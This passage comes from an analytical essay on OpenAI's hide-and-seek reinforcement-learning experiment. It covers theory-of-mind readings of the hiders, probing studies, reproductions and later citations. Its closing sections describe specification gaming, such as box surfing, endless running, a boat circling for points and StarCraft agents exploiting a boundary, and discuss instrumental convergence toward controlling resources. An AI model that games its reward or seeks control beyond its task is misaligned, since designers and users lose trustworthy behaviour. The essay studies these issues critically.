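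This objection can go too far, because it also applies to people. As the encyclopedia entry points out, they aren't psychic either and have to work out what others see from observable signs. Another problem is that explaining everything with rules takes many of them. Fletcher and Carruthers counted at least nine that Penn and Povinelli needed for the chimpanzee experiments of the time, and later experiments would require more.

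One proposed compromise uses what the psychologist Andrew Whiten called an *intervening variable*, a single internal state that links many signs to many responses. *Ravens attribute visual access to unseen competitors* (2016) describes this as the closest thing to a criterion that both sides could accept. Suppose an animal responds to each of five signs of being watched in four appropriate ways. It would need 20 rules to link every sign to every response directly, but only nine links if one internal state stood for "watched", with five leading in and four leading out. The case for a single state gets stronger as the number of signs and responses grows.

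Call and Tomasello (2008) similarly argue that an animal that understands another's goal can predict what happens next even in new situations, whereas one that has only learned what usually follows a certain behaviour can do so only in familiar or very similar situations.

### Why the hiders fit both readings

A hider might push a box into a doorway because its network represents that a seeker outside would otherwise see in. Or it might be following a rule such as "close any gap between here and the open floor". Training strengthens whatever leads to reward, and either one would lead to the same action in almost every layout. Randomizing the layouts doesn't rule out such a rule, which would work in any room.

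The dispute is simpler for hiders than for chimpanzees in one respect. A chimpanzee's competitor can have a clear line of sight to the food and still not notice it, but in the game, geometry alone determines whether a hider is seen. A hider that calculated this correctly would have all the information about the seeker's current view that could affect the hider's reward, although the seeker's memory of what it saw earlier would be a separate matter. So the main question is whether hiders calculate the seekers' lines of sight at all.

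Shelters give the hiders little reason to learn what the seekers can see. A shelter has to block the view from anywhere a seeker might go, and hiders can do this by enclosing themselves completely, without working out where any particular seeker is looking. Ducking behind a wall in the first stage would depend much more on where the seekers are.

Even then, a hider could use its own view as a shortcut. If a seeker has a clear line of sight to a hider, the hider also has one to the seeker, so a hider that looks around and finds no seekers can safely behave as though it is out of sight. But the shortcut fails when the hider has its back to a seeker, which may be able to see the hider without appearing in its observations.

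Hare and colleagues consider the same shortcut for chimpanzees, which might just go wherever they can't see the human competitor's face. They argue against it because the chimpanzees preferred the solid barrier to the split one, even though they could position themselves so that either barrier hid the competitor's face. Baker and colleagues report no comparable test of the hiders.

The agents' strategies don't seem to depend on the two teams sharing one network. Baker and colleagues also trained agents with separate networks, and these reached all six stages too, although they needed more play. A shared network that has played millions of games as a seeker could use that experience when it plays as a hider. This would resemble simulation theory in philosophy, which holds that people understand others by using their own minds as a model.

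### Looking for the seeker's view inside the network

Researchers can examine an artificial agent's network more easily than a chimpanzee's brain. Chen, Song and colleagues (2019) did this in *Visual Hide and Seek*, using a different game developed at about the same time as OpenAI's. A single hider had to avoid a seeker in an arena with fixed obstacles. The seeker did not learn. It was programmed to chase the hider on sight, go to the hider's last known position after losing sight of it, and then search. The hider had a 120-degree first-person view, earned 0.001 points for each step it survived and lost 1 point if the seeker caught it.

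Chen and colleagues fed the trained network's internal activity to a simple classifier, which predicted whether the hider could see the seeker and whether the seeker could see the hider. They did the same with untrained networks for comparison. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for four of their seven versions of the game.

| Version | Hider sees seeker: trained (untrained) | Seeker sees hider: trained (untrained) |
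|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 91 (77) | 75 (64) |
| Seeker moves randomly until it sees the hider | 96 (78) | 95 (65) |
| Extra reward for being out of view | 96 (78) | 95 (66) |
| Extra reward and a faster hider | 78 (72) | 63 (60) |

In the second version, the hider's network came to encode a lot of information about whether the seeker could see it, even though the hider received no reward for being out of view. Chen and colleagues conclude that their agents learn to recognise their own visibility.

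This may be too strong, because seeing and being seen usually go together. In the two versions where the classifier did best on the seeker's view, it did almost exactly as well on the hider's own view. If there were few moments when only one agent could see the other, the classifier could have scored highly on both questions by detecting a seeker in the image. Chen and colleagues don't report its accuracy on those moments separately.

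In the basic game, the hider learned to turn its back and run, so the seeker could more often see the hider without appearing in the hider's image. The network had no memory and therefore had little relevant information at those moments, which may explain why the classifier reached only 75%.

The faster hider with the extra reward is an even better reason for caution. It learned to follow the seeker from behind, watching it while staying out of its field of view. The classifier was right only 63% of the time, three points better than with an untrained network, even though the hider looks as if it keeps careful track of what the seeker can see. The network may have held the information in a form that a simple classifier couldn't read, or the hider may have used a simpler rule about staying behind the seeker.

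Chen and colleagues think fast hiders learned less because they could react late and still escape. Hiders with a moderate disadvantage, which had to compensate for it, developed the best representations. OpenAI's hiders might resemble the fast ones once they have a sound shelter, since they can then do well without keeping track of the seekers.

Two related projects provide less evidence on this question. *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019), from the Allen Institute for AI, reports that agents trained on a hide-and-seek variant called Cache encoded object permanence, free space and containment in their networks, which concern objects rather than another player's view. *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling* (2021) demonstrates perspective-taking in robots that play hide-and-seek, but the researchers set out to build that ability,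 so it isn't evidence that the ability appears by itself when agents train only to win.

### Experiments that could separate the readings

The obvious test, replacing the boxes with glass ones, would be hard to interpret, because a hider that kept building glass shelters might simply have no experience of glass. In 1998, the psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposed a way to avoid this problem in experiments with chimpanzees. The chimpanzees would first try on two kinds of goggles, one transparent and one opaque, with frames of different colours. They would then meet a competitor wearing one of the two. To predict what the competitor could see, a chimpanzee would have to apply its own experience of the goggles to someone else.

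Experiments on this principle have had mixed results. Ravens passed a version with peepholes, and chimpanzees passed one with coloured boxes, although some sceptics still think a rule about behaviour could explain both results. *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers* reports that dogs failed.

For hiders, the equivalent would be to add an input that marks each box as clear or opaque. Agents would learn what the marks mean with no seekers around, for example by looking for food behind boxes. The researchers would then freeze the network, put it into hide-and-seek with both kinds of box and record which ones it used. A hider that had learned only that using boxes earns reward should use both kinds equally, while one that could apply its own experience to the seekers should choose the opaque ones.

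A hider might also choose hiding places because they block its own view of the seekers. Researchers could test this by adding one-way glass to the simulator. Suppose a hider has learned how the glass works and can choose between two closed rooms. In the first, it can see out but seekers can't see in. In the second, seekers can see in but it can't see out. A hider that represents the seekers' view would choose the first room, while one that relies on not seeing seekers would choose the second and lose a point on every step that a seeker looked in.

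Giving some seekers a narrow cone of vision and others all-round vision, again with a mark to tell them apart, would test the same thing in the open. The shared network could learn what the marks mean while playing as a seeker, and only then play as a hider against marked seekers. A hider observes which way a visible seeker is facing, so it has the information it needs to slip behind the narrow-view seekers and avoid trying this with the others. The reward would have to take each seeker's field of view into account explicitly. Agents built on pretrained models would be less informative to test, because they may have learned about seeing from human writing.

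Passing these tests would still not show exactly what the network was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that simple neural networks have passed some demanding tests of attributing false beliefs, so an agent may be able to pass them without a concept of belief. Combining the behavioural tests with Chen's method would help, using only moments when the hider's view and the seeker's differ. If its classifier still worked, researchers could alter the activity it reads from "seen" to "unseen" and check whether a hider in the open stopped running for cover. If the hider did stop, that would be evidence that it uses the information, which a classifier alone can't provide.

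## How strong the evidence is that competition produced the strategies

Altering a trained network might reveal what a hider represents, but not what made it learn to build shelters and lock ramps in the first place. Baker and colleagues credit the autocurriculum, in which each team's progress set the other a new problem. They call the resulting strategies emergent, a word that can mean at least three things:

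- *Unrewarded*: no term in the reward asks for the behaviour directly.
- *Unforeseen*: the designers did not expect it.
- *Opponent-driven*: the agents learned it because the other team had improved.

These can occur separately. A chess program trained only on wins and losses may learn to castle even though castling itself was never rewarded, but any chess player could have predicted that. A robot that learns to cheat on a solo task may surprise its designers, though it never had an opponent.

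### Unrewarded and unforeseen strategies

The scoring rule does not mention boxes, ramps or locks, so the strategies were not directly rewarded. OpenAI adds that the agents had no direct incentive to explore either. But this standard is fairly easy to meet, because any agent trained only on the outcome of a game has to learn all its moves without direct rewards for them. Shelter building is also quite closely tied to what the reward measures, because a single well-placed box can start earning points. Ramp defence and box surfing are much less closely tied to it.

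The designers also helped by supplying boxes too tall to climb, ramps that reach the top of them, and locks that opponents can't undo. Dharna and colleagues describe how the designers kept revising the game as agents found exploits. So the published runs show what competition produced in a game that people had already adjusted in response to earlier exploits.

The evidence that some strategies were unforeseen is mostly the researchers' own testimony. Quanta Magazine reports that the first four stages did not surprise them, and Baker and colleagues express surprise only about the last two. The sixth stage is easy to predict after watching a seeker ride a box, so box surfing is the only clear case of an unforeseen strategy.

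The fact that a strategy is surprising is poor evidence that competition produced it. The 26 cases that Dharna and colleagues collect include an algorithm that designed seemingly impossible quantum-optics experiments without an opponent. Surfing depends on a quirk of the simulator, and a lone agent with some other reason to look over walls might have found it too.

### What the training runs show

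The best argument that opponents drove the strategies combines the scoring rule with the order of events. Against seekers that only chase, a hider that drags the ramps away gains nothing and loses time it needs for building. Ramp defence therefore had no advantage in training until the seekers used ramps, and it appeared about 10 million episodes after they did. Surfing likewise gained nothing for seekers that could still push a ramp up to the shelter.

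The argument is weaker for shelter building. A shelter helps hiders against any seeker that chases competently, even one that follows a fixed script. To learn to build shelters, the hiders needed an opponent, but perhaps not one that was improving.

Baker and colleagues plot their main result over only three training runs, each with a different random seed, which sets chance factors such as the network's starting values. All three runs may have gone through every stage in the same order, but a set-up that does so only 40% of the time would still produce that result about 6% of the time. Their runs with separate networks for the two teams also reached all six stages, which makes a fluke less likely.

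They also changed parts of the set-up to see how far the agents would get:

| Set-up | Stages reached |
|---|---|
| Teams of one to three, random walls (the main game) | Six |
| Teams of one to three, no walls | Four |
| One hider against one seeker, no walls | Two |
| Value network that receives only what the agent observes | Three |
| Batches of 8,000 or 16,000 | Fewer than four |

Two teams compete under the same scoring rule in every row, yet the number of stages ranges from two to six, so competition alone was not enough. The agents also needed a varied arena, a lot of data for each update and, during training, information about things they couldn't see.

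Batch size is the amount of play that training uses for each adjustment of the network, measured here in ten-step fragments. According to OpenAI, larger batches made training much faster in real time, although from 32,000 upwards batch size made little difference to the number of episodes the agents needed. Agents trained with smaller batches never reached ramp defence "in the allotted number of episodes", but they might have with more training. Small batches probably work less well because the events that teach a new strategy, such as a seeker getting over a wall by luck, are rare at first. A small batch may contain hardly any of them, and noise from the rest of the play can obscure their effect on the network.

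The value network normally receives the full state of the arena. When Baker and colleagues masked whatever the agent itself couldn't see, the seekers still learned to use ramps, but the hiders never learned to defend against them. One likely reason is that hiders in a shelter can't see a seeker coming with a ramp. With the full state, the value network can lower its prediction as soon as the ramp starts to move towards the shelter, which links the loose ramp to the defeat that follows. With the mask, the prediction may not fall until the seeker drops into the shelter.

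The effects of the walls and the team size are harder to explain. Without walls, the hiders have to make every side of a shelter out of boxes, and a lone hider has only 96 steps to do it. If its shelters often have gaps, a seeker can do fairly well by walking round the shelters and needs a ramp less. This would explain why the one-against-one games stalled after shelter building, but it is a guess. Some of these set-ups might also have produced further strategies with more training.

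Freezing one of the teams would be a more direct test. Researchers could take hiders that already lock ramps, stop them from learning, and train new seekers against them from scratch. If the new seekers learned to surf, surfing would require a strong opponent but not the earlier rounds of the arms race. If they learned nothing, seekers probably need the earlier rounds as training, perhaps because they have to practice with ramps before they can combine a ramp with a box. Baker and colleagues don't report such a test, so we can't tell from their results whether learning to surf requires only a strong opponent or also the earlier rounds.

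### Choosing where the games start

Some evidence on learnability comes from *Accelerate Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Games with Subgame Curriculum Learning* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2023), which changed the starting positions. Yi Wu worked on both this paper and OpenAI's experiment. The paper begins with a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors in which Player 1 gets a point only for winning *n* rounds in a row, and the game ends with no score at the first draw or loss. If both players choose randomly, the chance of a point is (1/3)^*n*, which for ten rounds is one in 59,049. An agent that always starts from round one will therefore typically play tens of thousands of games before it learns anything about winning.

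The problem becomes easy if training can start partway through a game. The agent first practises only the last round, where one game in three earns a point. Once it has learned what reaching the last round is worth, it practises the round before that, and so on. The number of games it needs then grows in proportion to *n* instead of 3^*n*.

Their method does something similar without knowing the right order in advance. It stores situations from earlier games and restarts 70% of new games from one of them. It more often picks situations where the value estimates have been changing quickly or where the two sides' estimates differ, which are signs that there is more to learn.

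Chen and colleagues tried this on a small version of the quadrant environment with two hiders, one seeker, one box and one ramp. Both ordinary self-play and their method went through the first four stages, but their method took half as much play. It started many games with hiders already inside the room while they were learning to build, and many with the seeker near a wall while it was learning to use the ramp.

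This suggests that during much of ordinary training, agents don't encounter useful situations. The opponent determines which skills are worth having, but luck strongly affects when an agent finds them. The result doesn't show that agents can learn these skills without competition, because they played against each other under both methods.

### Training without an opponent

Baker and colleagues compared competition with two methods that have no opponent and instead use *intrinsic motivation*, which rewards an agent for exploring. One was the count-based exploration that also served as a baseline in their transfer tests. The other was *random network distillation*, in which an agent trains one network to predict the output of another whose weights are random and fixed. The predictions are usually poor for unfamiliar observations, so the size of the error measures novelty and serves as the reward.

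The results depended heavily on what counted as new. When the count covered only the boxes' positions on the floor, agents moved around and pushed boxes more than in any other condition. As Baker and colleagues added rotation and velocity, and then everything a hide-and-seek agent observes, movement fell sharply, especially that of the boxes. An agent rewarded for any new combination of many numbers can earn the reward without touching anything. With the full set of observations, random network distillation did slightly better than counting. In OpenAI's description, the exploring agents moved objects "in a seemingly undirected fashion", while the hide-and-seek agents built shelters.

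Baker and colleagues conclude that a researcher who uses count-based exploration has to pick out the interesting features by hand, whereas competition does this automatically. That seems right for this environment. But the comparison is flawed as evidence about competition, because it removes the opponent and changes the goal at the same time. An agent rewarded for novelty has no reason to build a shelter or stay in one.

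The shelter-construction test is a fairer comparison. Untrained agents, working alone, learned to enclose a cylinder at least as well as agents that had played hide-and-seek. So agents can learn to enclose something without competition if a researcher writes a reward for it. In hide-and-seek, researchers didn't have to write that reward, or a separate one for dealing with ramps, because the agents were competing.

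### Games in which hiders also eat

The two food-gathering variants are a modest check on whether the stages depend on the exact reward. In the five-pellet version, the amount the hiders ate stopped rising when the seekers learned to use ramps, and rose again once the hiders learned ramp defence.

Eating is a useful measure of success because it is separate from the box and ramp statistics that Baker and colleagues used to identify stages. It changed in the way the arms-race account predicts.

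The version with a single moving food pellet suggests that competition alone does not explain the strategies. The hiders faced the same kind of opponent throughout, but a slightly larger feeding area made them ignore the food instead of building a shelter around it.

### Reproductions

OpenAI released the code for the environment but not the system it used for training, which made the experiment hard to repeat. In May 2024, a user asked on the repository's issues page whether anyone could reproduce the training code. The few other open issues included complaints about import errors and environment files that wouldn't run.

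Despite the open request from one user, a group in China had already reproduced the first four stages. In *SRL*, Mei, Fu and colleagues (2023) tested their new system for large-scale reinforcement learning on hide-and-seek, with the same environment configuration, network design and PPO settings as the original. Their agents reached ramp defence up to five times faster in real time than OpenAI had reported, and in fewer games.

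The researchers then doubled the size of the arena without making the episodes longer, so the hiders had to find objects across a larger area in the same preparation time. The agents still learned ramp defence, but took almost twice as long with the same computing resources. The first four stages therefore don't depend on one training system or one size of arena.

The experiment's computing demands help explain why reproductions are rare. Mei and colleagues tried to run the experiment on existing open-source systems, and none could handle batches of 320,000 steps and reproduce the results. Their own largest run used more than 15,000 processor cores and 32 high-end graphics processors.

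This is good evidence, but it isn't fully independent, since Yi Wu is a co-author of this paper too, and it stops at stage four. Mei and colleagues even describe the original experiment as having four stages, and they measured the time to ramp defence without reporting what happened afterwards. The small version that Chen and colleagues used also ended with ramp defence. Neither group claims that its agents tried and failed to surf, and OpenAI's seekers needed another 270 million episodes to learn surfing. Even so, only the first four stages have support from elsewhere, and the evidence for the last two, which are the ones that surprised people, comes from OpenAI's own runs.

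### A replication that rewarded closing doors

Despite its title, *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) is much less helpful. Kamal, Niazi and Afzal let their agents fly, which made ramps pointless, so they left ramps out. They built rooms with doors and windows that hiders could block with movable props, one for each opening.

The hiders earned a small reward for every frame in which they stayed hidden and a further reward for each door or window they closed. They trained through four levels of increasing difficulty, and an episode ended as soon as an agent achieved the next strategy. Under these conditions, "fort building" appeared after 2.3 million steps. This is unsurprising, since the researchers had foreseen the strategy and rewarded it directly.

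Kamal and colleagues say that their seekers reached the "ramp use" stage by flying up or down through windows, but competition did not clearly produce this behaviour. The seekers first trained for 5.3 million steps without facing hiders that could build. When they met those hiders in a second phase, their reward fell steeply because they could no longer see anyone. Flying through windows was not a response to a new defence, whereas OpenAI's ramp use was.

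They also trained hiders without the staged levels, and these only learned to run away. This run was too short to be evidence about OpenAI's result, or to show that competition can't produce shelters unless someone designs a curriculum. It lasted just 3.3 million steps, while OpenAI's hiders started to build after about 25 million episodes of 240 steps each, or some six billion steps, which is about 1,800 times as many.

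Kamal and colleagues overlook this difference in units. They report cutting the time to shelter building from 25 million steps to 2.3 million, but the first figure should be about six billion. The correct figure would make their agents look even faster, but the speed comes from an easier task and a more helpful reward. The paper does show how quickly agents learn a strategy when the designers already know which one they want and reward it.

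### Agents that start with knowledge of the world

Unlike OpenAI's experiment, *AgentGarten* (October 2026) starts with a capable pretrained model. The hider prepares the scene, and then the seeker takes its turn. Both see only rendered images and act by writing short Python programs. After every five games, each side reviews its own programs and what it was allowed to see, then adds lessons to a written playbook for the next round. The model's weights don't change between rounds, so experience carries over only through the playbook.

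Starting with empty playbooks and playing five games a round, hiders were building shelters out of panels by round 4 (within 20 games), and seekers were using ramps to cross walls by round 10 (within 50 games). OpenAI's agents took about 25 million and 100 million games, respectively.

The *AgentGarten* report warns against dividing one set of numbers by the other, which would suggest an improvement of more than a millionfold, because the two kinds of agent were learning different things. OpenAI's agents received exact coordinates, but they began with random weights and had to learn how objects move, what a ramp does and how to work with teammates. The pretrained agents already had general knowledge of tools and space, and mainly had to learn to apply it through a camera and a few commands. The report's abstract is worded less carefully, presenting four rounds against "millions" as a substantial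 gain in learning efficiency.

Prior knowledge also changes what we can conclude from the result about emergence. Human writing often mentions barricades and ladders, and it includes many accounts of OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, so the model's training text may well have contained descriptions of these strategies. An agent that blocks a doorway could be applying what it learned from that text, without any pressure from an opponent.

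In one game, a seeker placed a ramp, jumped, fell short, then moved the ramp closer to the wall and tried again. It was apparently using the right strategy from the start but needed practice carrying it out. If that was typical, the gap between round 4 and round 10 may reflect the difficulty of moving a ramp by camera, rather than the time the seekers took to find a strategy against shelters.

The opponents may still have helped. A seeker that loses because it can't get into a closed room has a reason to write down that it needs a way over the wall. The researchers could test this by giving the same model the same number of rounds alone, with the task of getting into a closed room, and checking whether it started using the ramp later than it did against opponents. The published account covers one recorded run, includes no such control and does not mention ramp defence.

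### Doubts about novelty and how far it can go

Experts disagreed about the importance of the 2019 results from the start. Wojciech Jaśkowski, a computer scientist at the Swiss company Nnaisense, told Quanta Magazine that he was "rather skeptical" about the work's usefulness. He questioned whether it was surprising, given the strategies AI had already found in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II, and he saw no groundbreaking methods.

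He had a point about the methods, and Baker and colleagues themselves stress that their algorithms were standard. Self-play had also produced sequences of discoveries before. Dharna and colleagues quote David Silver of DeepMind, who recalls that the Go program AlphaGo Zero first rediscovered the corner openings that human players had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own.

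Igor Mordatch replied that hide-and-seek was different because the agents had room to grow and taught themselves to make their own tools. The agents arranged boxes and ramps that the researchers had given them, so "make" is an overstatement. But hide-and-seek does differ from Go. A Go player's only action is to place a stone, whereas the rules of hide-and-seek don't specify a use for boxes. The agents had to find one themselves, and the seekers later found another.

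Marc Toussaint asked whether such training fits agents to one niche or gives them a general ability to solve new problems. That question is harder to answer, but the weak transfer results favour the first possibility. They count against the larger hope that an arms race in a simple game will produce generally capable agents, but not against the claim that competition produced the strategies, since competition could easily produce skills that work in only one environment.

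OpenAI suggested in its announcement that agents adapting to one another "may one day produce extremely complex and intelligent behavior". But Baker and colleagues write in the paper that this particular game has a bounded space of strategies, and that agents will probably not get past the six stages unless someone extends the environment.

The end point is even clearer in the small room that Chen and colleagues used. They treat ramp defence there as a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can gain by changing its strategy alone. Once both teams reach it, competition gives them no further reason to change.

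Danny Lange, then head of AI at the games company Unity, wondered in Quanta Magazine whether agents like these would one day invent a ladder. The hiders and seekers in the 2019 experiment couldn't unless someone first added an action to the game for fastening two objects together.

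## How the experiment has been cited, and as evidence of what

Journalists were the first to interpret the experiment, and they stressed invention and rule-breaking in their headlines. Quanta Magazine's headline was about machines inventing new tools, and the headline of the TechCrunch report that the World Economic Forum republished was about them learning to "break the rules".

Both phrases are stronger than the paper's claims. Baker and colleagues wrote about tool *use*, and the boxes and ramps were in the arena from the start. The agents also could not break any rule the simulator enforced; for example, no seeker ever undid a hider's lock. Surfing and endless running broke only rules that the researchers had assumed but never programmed. Pushing a ramp out through a wall comes closer to real rule-breaking, since the simulator was supposed to keep solid objects apart.

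Quanta's mistake about the scoring matters more for the question of deception. If the seekers lost a point only if they had found nobody by the end of the round, the game would be much more like the children's version, in which a hider has to keep its location secret until time runs out.

Researchers have cited the experiment for several different claims, which a citation count can't separate. An index such as Google Scholar counts a paper that relies on the result the same as one that only uses the game. A count for the paper can also miss some uses of the experiment, because some writers instead cite OpenAI's announcement, which has a different title, *Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Interaction*.

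### Competition and open-ended skill

The most direct use of the experiment is as an example of an arms race. Anne, Turati and colleagues cite it this way in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (January 2026), writing that self-play led to a succession of strategies on each side. This is a fair summary, at least of the four stages that other groups have reproduced.

One paper mentions the experiment only as background, but its approach suggests a way to learn more from the experiment. Self-play looks for the most robust strategy, whereas the paper aims to find many different ways of winning. It improves a method called GAME, which evolves a variety of strategies against a fixed set of opponents, then fixes some of those strategies and evolves the other side.

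The difficult part is choosing which opponents to hold fixed. The original version of GAME chose opponents that behaved differently from one another. Anne and colleagues run a tournament first and use the results to choose. In a game of cat and mouse, two mice may move quite differently but pose much the same challenge because they do well against the same cats and badly against the same cats. One of the new methods therefore picks mice against which the cats would rank in different orders. Choosing opponents by tournament led to better and more varied strategies in Pong, in a cat-and-mouse game and in a game with several pursuers and evaders.

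They also point out that a higher score in such a game can mean one side has improved or the other has got worse. Baker and colleagues had the same problem with their reward curves. A tournament between hiders and seekers saved at each of the six stages would show, for instance, how much locking the spare boxes helps against seekers that surf, and whether the latest hiders have become worse against seekers that only chase.

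The introduction to *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) cites Baker and colleagues as the source of a game rather than as evidence for open-ended learning. The paper describes DeepMind's XLand project, which trained agents on a huge range of games in simulated 3D worlds and kept a version of hide-and-seek out of training to use as a test. When the paper discusses autocurricula, it cites Leibo and colleagues.

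XLand builds each player's goal from simple relations, such as being near, holding or seeing something, and their opposites. The seeker's goal is to see the hider, and the hider's goal is not to be seen by the seeker. Each player gets a point for every step on which it meets its goal, for up to 900 steps. As in OpenAI's version, the score does not depend on what the seeker believes.

The XLand agents played hide-and-seek well without having trained on it. They also learned other unfamiliar tasks quickly. On a range of hand-designed tasks, they scored about 39% of the theoretical maximum with no practice and 77% after roughly half an hour of extra training. Agents trained from scratch for the same time scored about 9%, with zero on most of the tasks.

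This is much better than Baker and colleagues' result, where the agents learned to enclose a cylinder slightly more slowly than untrained ones, though the two sets of tests are too different to compare the numbers directly. But XLand isn't good evidence that competition alone produces general skill, because its games ranged from fully competitive to fully cooperative, and the training system kept changing which games the agents played as they improved. Stooke and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning on a fixed mix of games did not succeed, and that changing the selection was particularly important. Given both results, I think the variety of games produced the general skill that competition in a single game had not.

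*Reward is enough*, also from 2021, does not mention the experiment, though it seems an even more natural place to cite it. Silver, Singh and colleagues propose that maximising reward in a rich enough environment could produce most or all of the abilities that make up intelligence. Their main example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for winning at Go and −1 for losing, and discovered new openings without any separate reward for good openings.

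Hide-and-seek fits this pattern, since a very simple score led to building, climbing and surfing. Silver and colleagues treat other agents as part of the environment, so they would explain this a little differently from Baker and colleagues. On their view, the hiders' environment becomes harder when the seekers learn to use ramps, and the hiders learn to cope with it. The two explanations are compatible. The 2019 experiment also shows that learning opponents can make a fairly simple arena demanding, whereas Silver and colleagues mostly have the natural world in mind.

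Silver and colleagues also suggest that intelligence may emerge under many different rewards. Hide-and-seek supports this less well, since a slightly larger feeding area was enough to make the hiders ignore the food. The result is still consistent with the hypothesis, which doesn't guarantee how much experience an agent needs, and they accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments. These allowances make the hypothesis hard to test with a game like this one.

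*AgentGarten* cites the 2019 study for something slightly different again, that a simple physical world with movable objects can support increasingly sophisticated strategies. This gives the environment much of the credit. The project's other experiments also suggest that its agents don't need an opposing team to improve. The researchers used the same kind of written playbooks in four worlds without one:

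- Two cars had to swap ends of a one-lane bridge. Their time fell from 71 seconds in the first round to 41 in the fourth.
- Two dogs had to herd four sheep into a pen. They penned three in the first round and all four in every later one.
- A wheel loader had to move rocks around a quarry. It scored 30, 0, 30 and then 90.9 out of 100.
- An agent had to keep a dog engaged by petting it and playing with it. Its score rose from 13 to 19.

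Each world had only one episode per round, so some of this could be luck, as the loader's zero suggests. But if these agents improve at herding sheep by reviewing their mistakes, they may have learned to use ramps the same way, and the opponent may have provided little more than a closed room to get into.

### Flaws in the environment

A second group of writers cites the experiment for its exploits. *Specification Gaming Examples* is a public list that Victoria Krakovna, now at Google DeepMind, first posted in 2018. Its hide-and-seek entry covers box surfing, endless running, hiders pushing ramps out of the arena and seekers launching themselves off ramps. The entry omits shelters and locked ramps, the strategies that take up most of the paper.

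The list defines specification gaming as behaviour that satisfies the literal specification of an objective "without achieving the intended outcome". Many of its entries fit this definition easily, such as a program that was supposed to sort lists but learned to output an empty list, which counts as sorted. Box surfing fits less easily, because the seekers were supposed to find the hiders and they did so by surfing. It counts as specification gaming only if the intended outcome includes finding the hiders in a physically sensible way.

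Rudner and Toner (2021) use the same example in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They mention "surfing" on boxes as one of the physically impossible ways simulated robots have learned to move. They point out that what the designers want, the objective the designers write down and what the system does can all differ.

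They consider exploits of simulators among the less worrying cases for policymakers, because these usually become obvious well before anyone uses the system in the real world. They are more concerned about subtle problems that appear only over long periods or at large scale, such as recommendation systems that keep people engaged by showing them extremist content.

The hide-and-seek experiment partly supports this, since the researchers noticed surfing and nobody was harmed. But surfing appeared only after some 270 million episodes in which the game had seemed to be finished, so an exploit that is obvious once it happens can still take a very long time to appear.

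The fullest discussion is in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna and colleagues, August 2026), which divides its accounts of unwanted behaviour in simpler systems into flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment. In cases of flawed reward, the score fails to capture what the designers wanted. The paper's example is CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent received points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and went round in circles, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

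In the second group, the score may be a good measure of what the designers wanted, but a gap in the simulated world lets the agent achieve it by unintended means. Dharna and colleagues put hide-and-seek in this group, though they say it "could easily have gone" in the first, because the researchers stopped endless running by adding both a penalty to the reward and walls to the environment.

This is an odd way to classify a flaw, because the same behaviour is classified differently depending on how researchers fix it. In another of their cases, agents playing StarCraft II learned to run out of the area where they had control of their units, and the game's built-in AI then took over and fought well on their behalf. Dharna and colleagues count this as a flaw in the environment because the researchers changed how the boundary worked. They write that it would have been a flaw in the reward if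 the researchers had penalised the agents instead.

Their more general distinction gives a better reason. The hide-and-seek reward measured what it was meant to measure, since a hider running away behind a wall is hidden and a seeker on a box does see the hiders. A boat circling in a lagoon, by contrast, isn't winning a race. The researchers could have prevented surfing without changing the reward, by making the move action work only when an agent was on the ground.

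Whether the reward was flawed depends on what the designers wanted. If they only wanted hiders to stay hidden, it was fine. Dharna and colleagues write that the designers wanted creative strategies like those a human might try, which a reward for staying out of sight doesn't specify. On this view, endless running also resulted from a flaw in the reward, since the hiders scored perfectly while the contest stopped producing anything new. A 2020 DeepMind blog post avoided the problem by using the broader category of specification gaming, which includes exploiting simulator bugs.

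These sources agree about what happened, but they are not independent. Krakovna co-authored *AI Finds A Way*, and Rudner and Toner refer readers to her list for more examples. All three sources rely on OpenAI's 2019 announcement for the exploits, so repeated citation has made box surfing well known without adding to the evidence for it.

### Control of objects as a means to an end

The struggle over boxes and ramps could also support what AI safety researchers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that agents with very different goals would have reason to seek some of the same things, such as resources, because these are useful for almost any goal.

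Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it might learn to use vehicles, quarry new pebbles, persuade people to help or build a company. They take this as a sign that even a trivial reward could lead to general intelligence. Someone worried about safety would notice that the agent would also have gained control of a quarry and a company without being asked to.

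Something similar happens in hide-and-seek on a very small scale. The hiders get no direct reward for using objects, but by the sixth stage they try to lock everything they aren't building with. Someone who watched only games from that stage might think the hiders had learned to want control in general.

The hiders seem to have learned two separate responses to two particular ways of losing, rather than a general tendency to secure whatever might matter. They secured the ramps only once the seekers were climbing them, then left spare boxes unlocked for almost 350 million episodes, until the seekers had learned to surf. Hiders with a general tendency would probably have locked the spare boxes sooner, at least in games where they had time left over.

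A more basic objection is that the game makes these objects useful by design and lets the first team to reach an object keep it by locking it. The game is also zero-sum, so the hiders benefit from denying the seekers useful objects, even ones they have no use for themselves. Under these rules, it is unsurprising that controlling objects was an effective strategy.

This objection doesn't refute instrumental convergence, which only predicts that agents will seek control of things that help them. The real world also contains many useful things that people compete for. But hide-and-seek is a very easy test of that prediction, because the agents had hundreds of millions of games in which to learn that locking certain objects led to reward. The worry about advanced AI is that a system might work out the value of money or computing power in a situation it has never trained on, and the hide-and-seek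 agents' weak transfer results give little sign of that ability.

Adding useless objects would make the test harder, such as blocks too low to hide behind and too small to climb, marked so that the agents could tell them from useful ones. If hiders with time to spare still locked these blocks, they would have learned something broader than the game required. If they ignored them, the simpler explanation would be enough.

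### Deception

Krakovna's list, Rudner and Toner's brief and *AI Finds A Way* all describe hide-and-seek alongside exploits that they call deceptive, but none of them presents the hiders as deceiving the seekers. This is only weak evidence of how specialists would classify the hiders, because these works are collections of exploits rather than surveys of deception.

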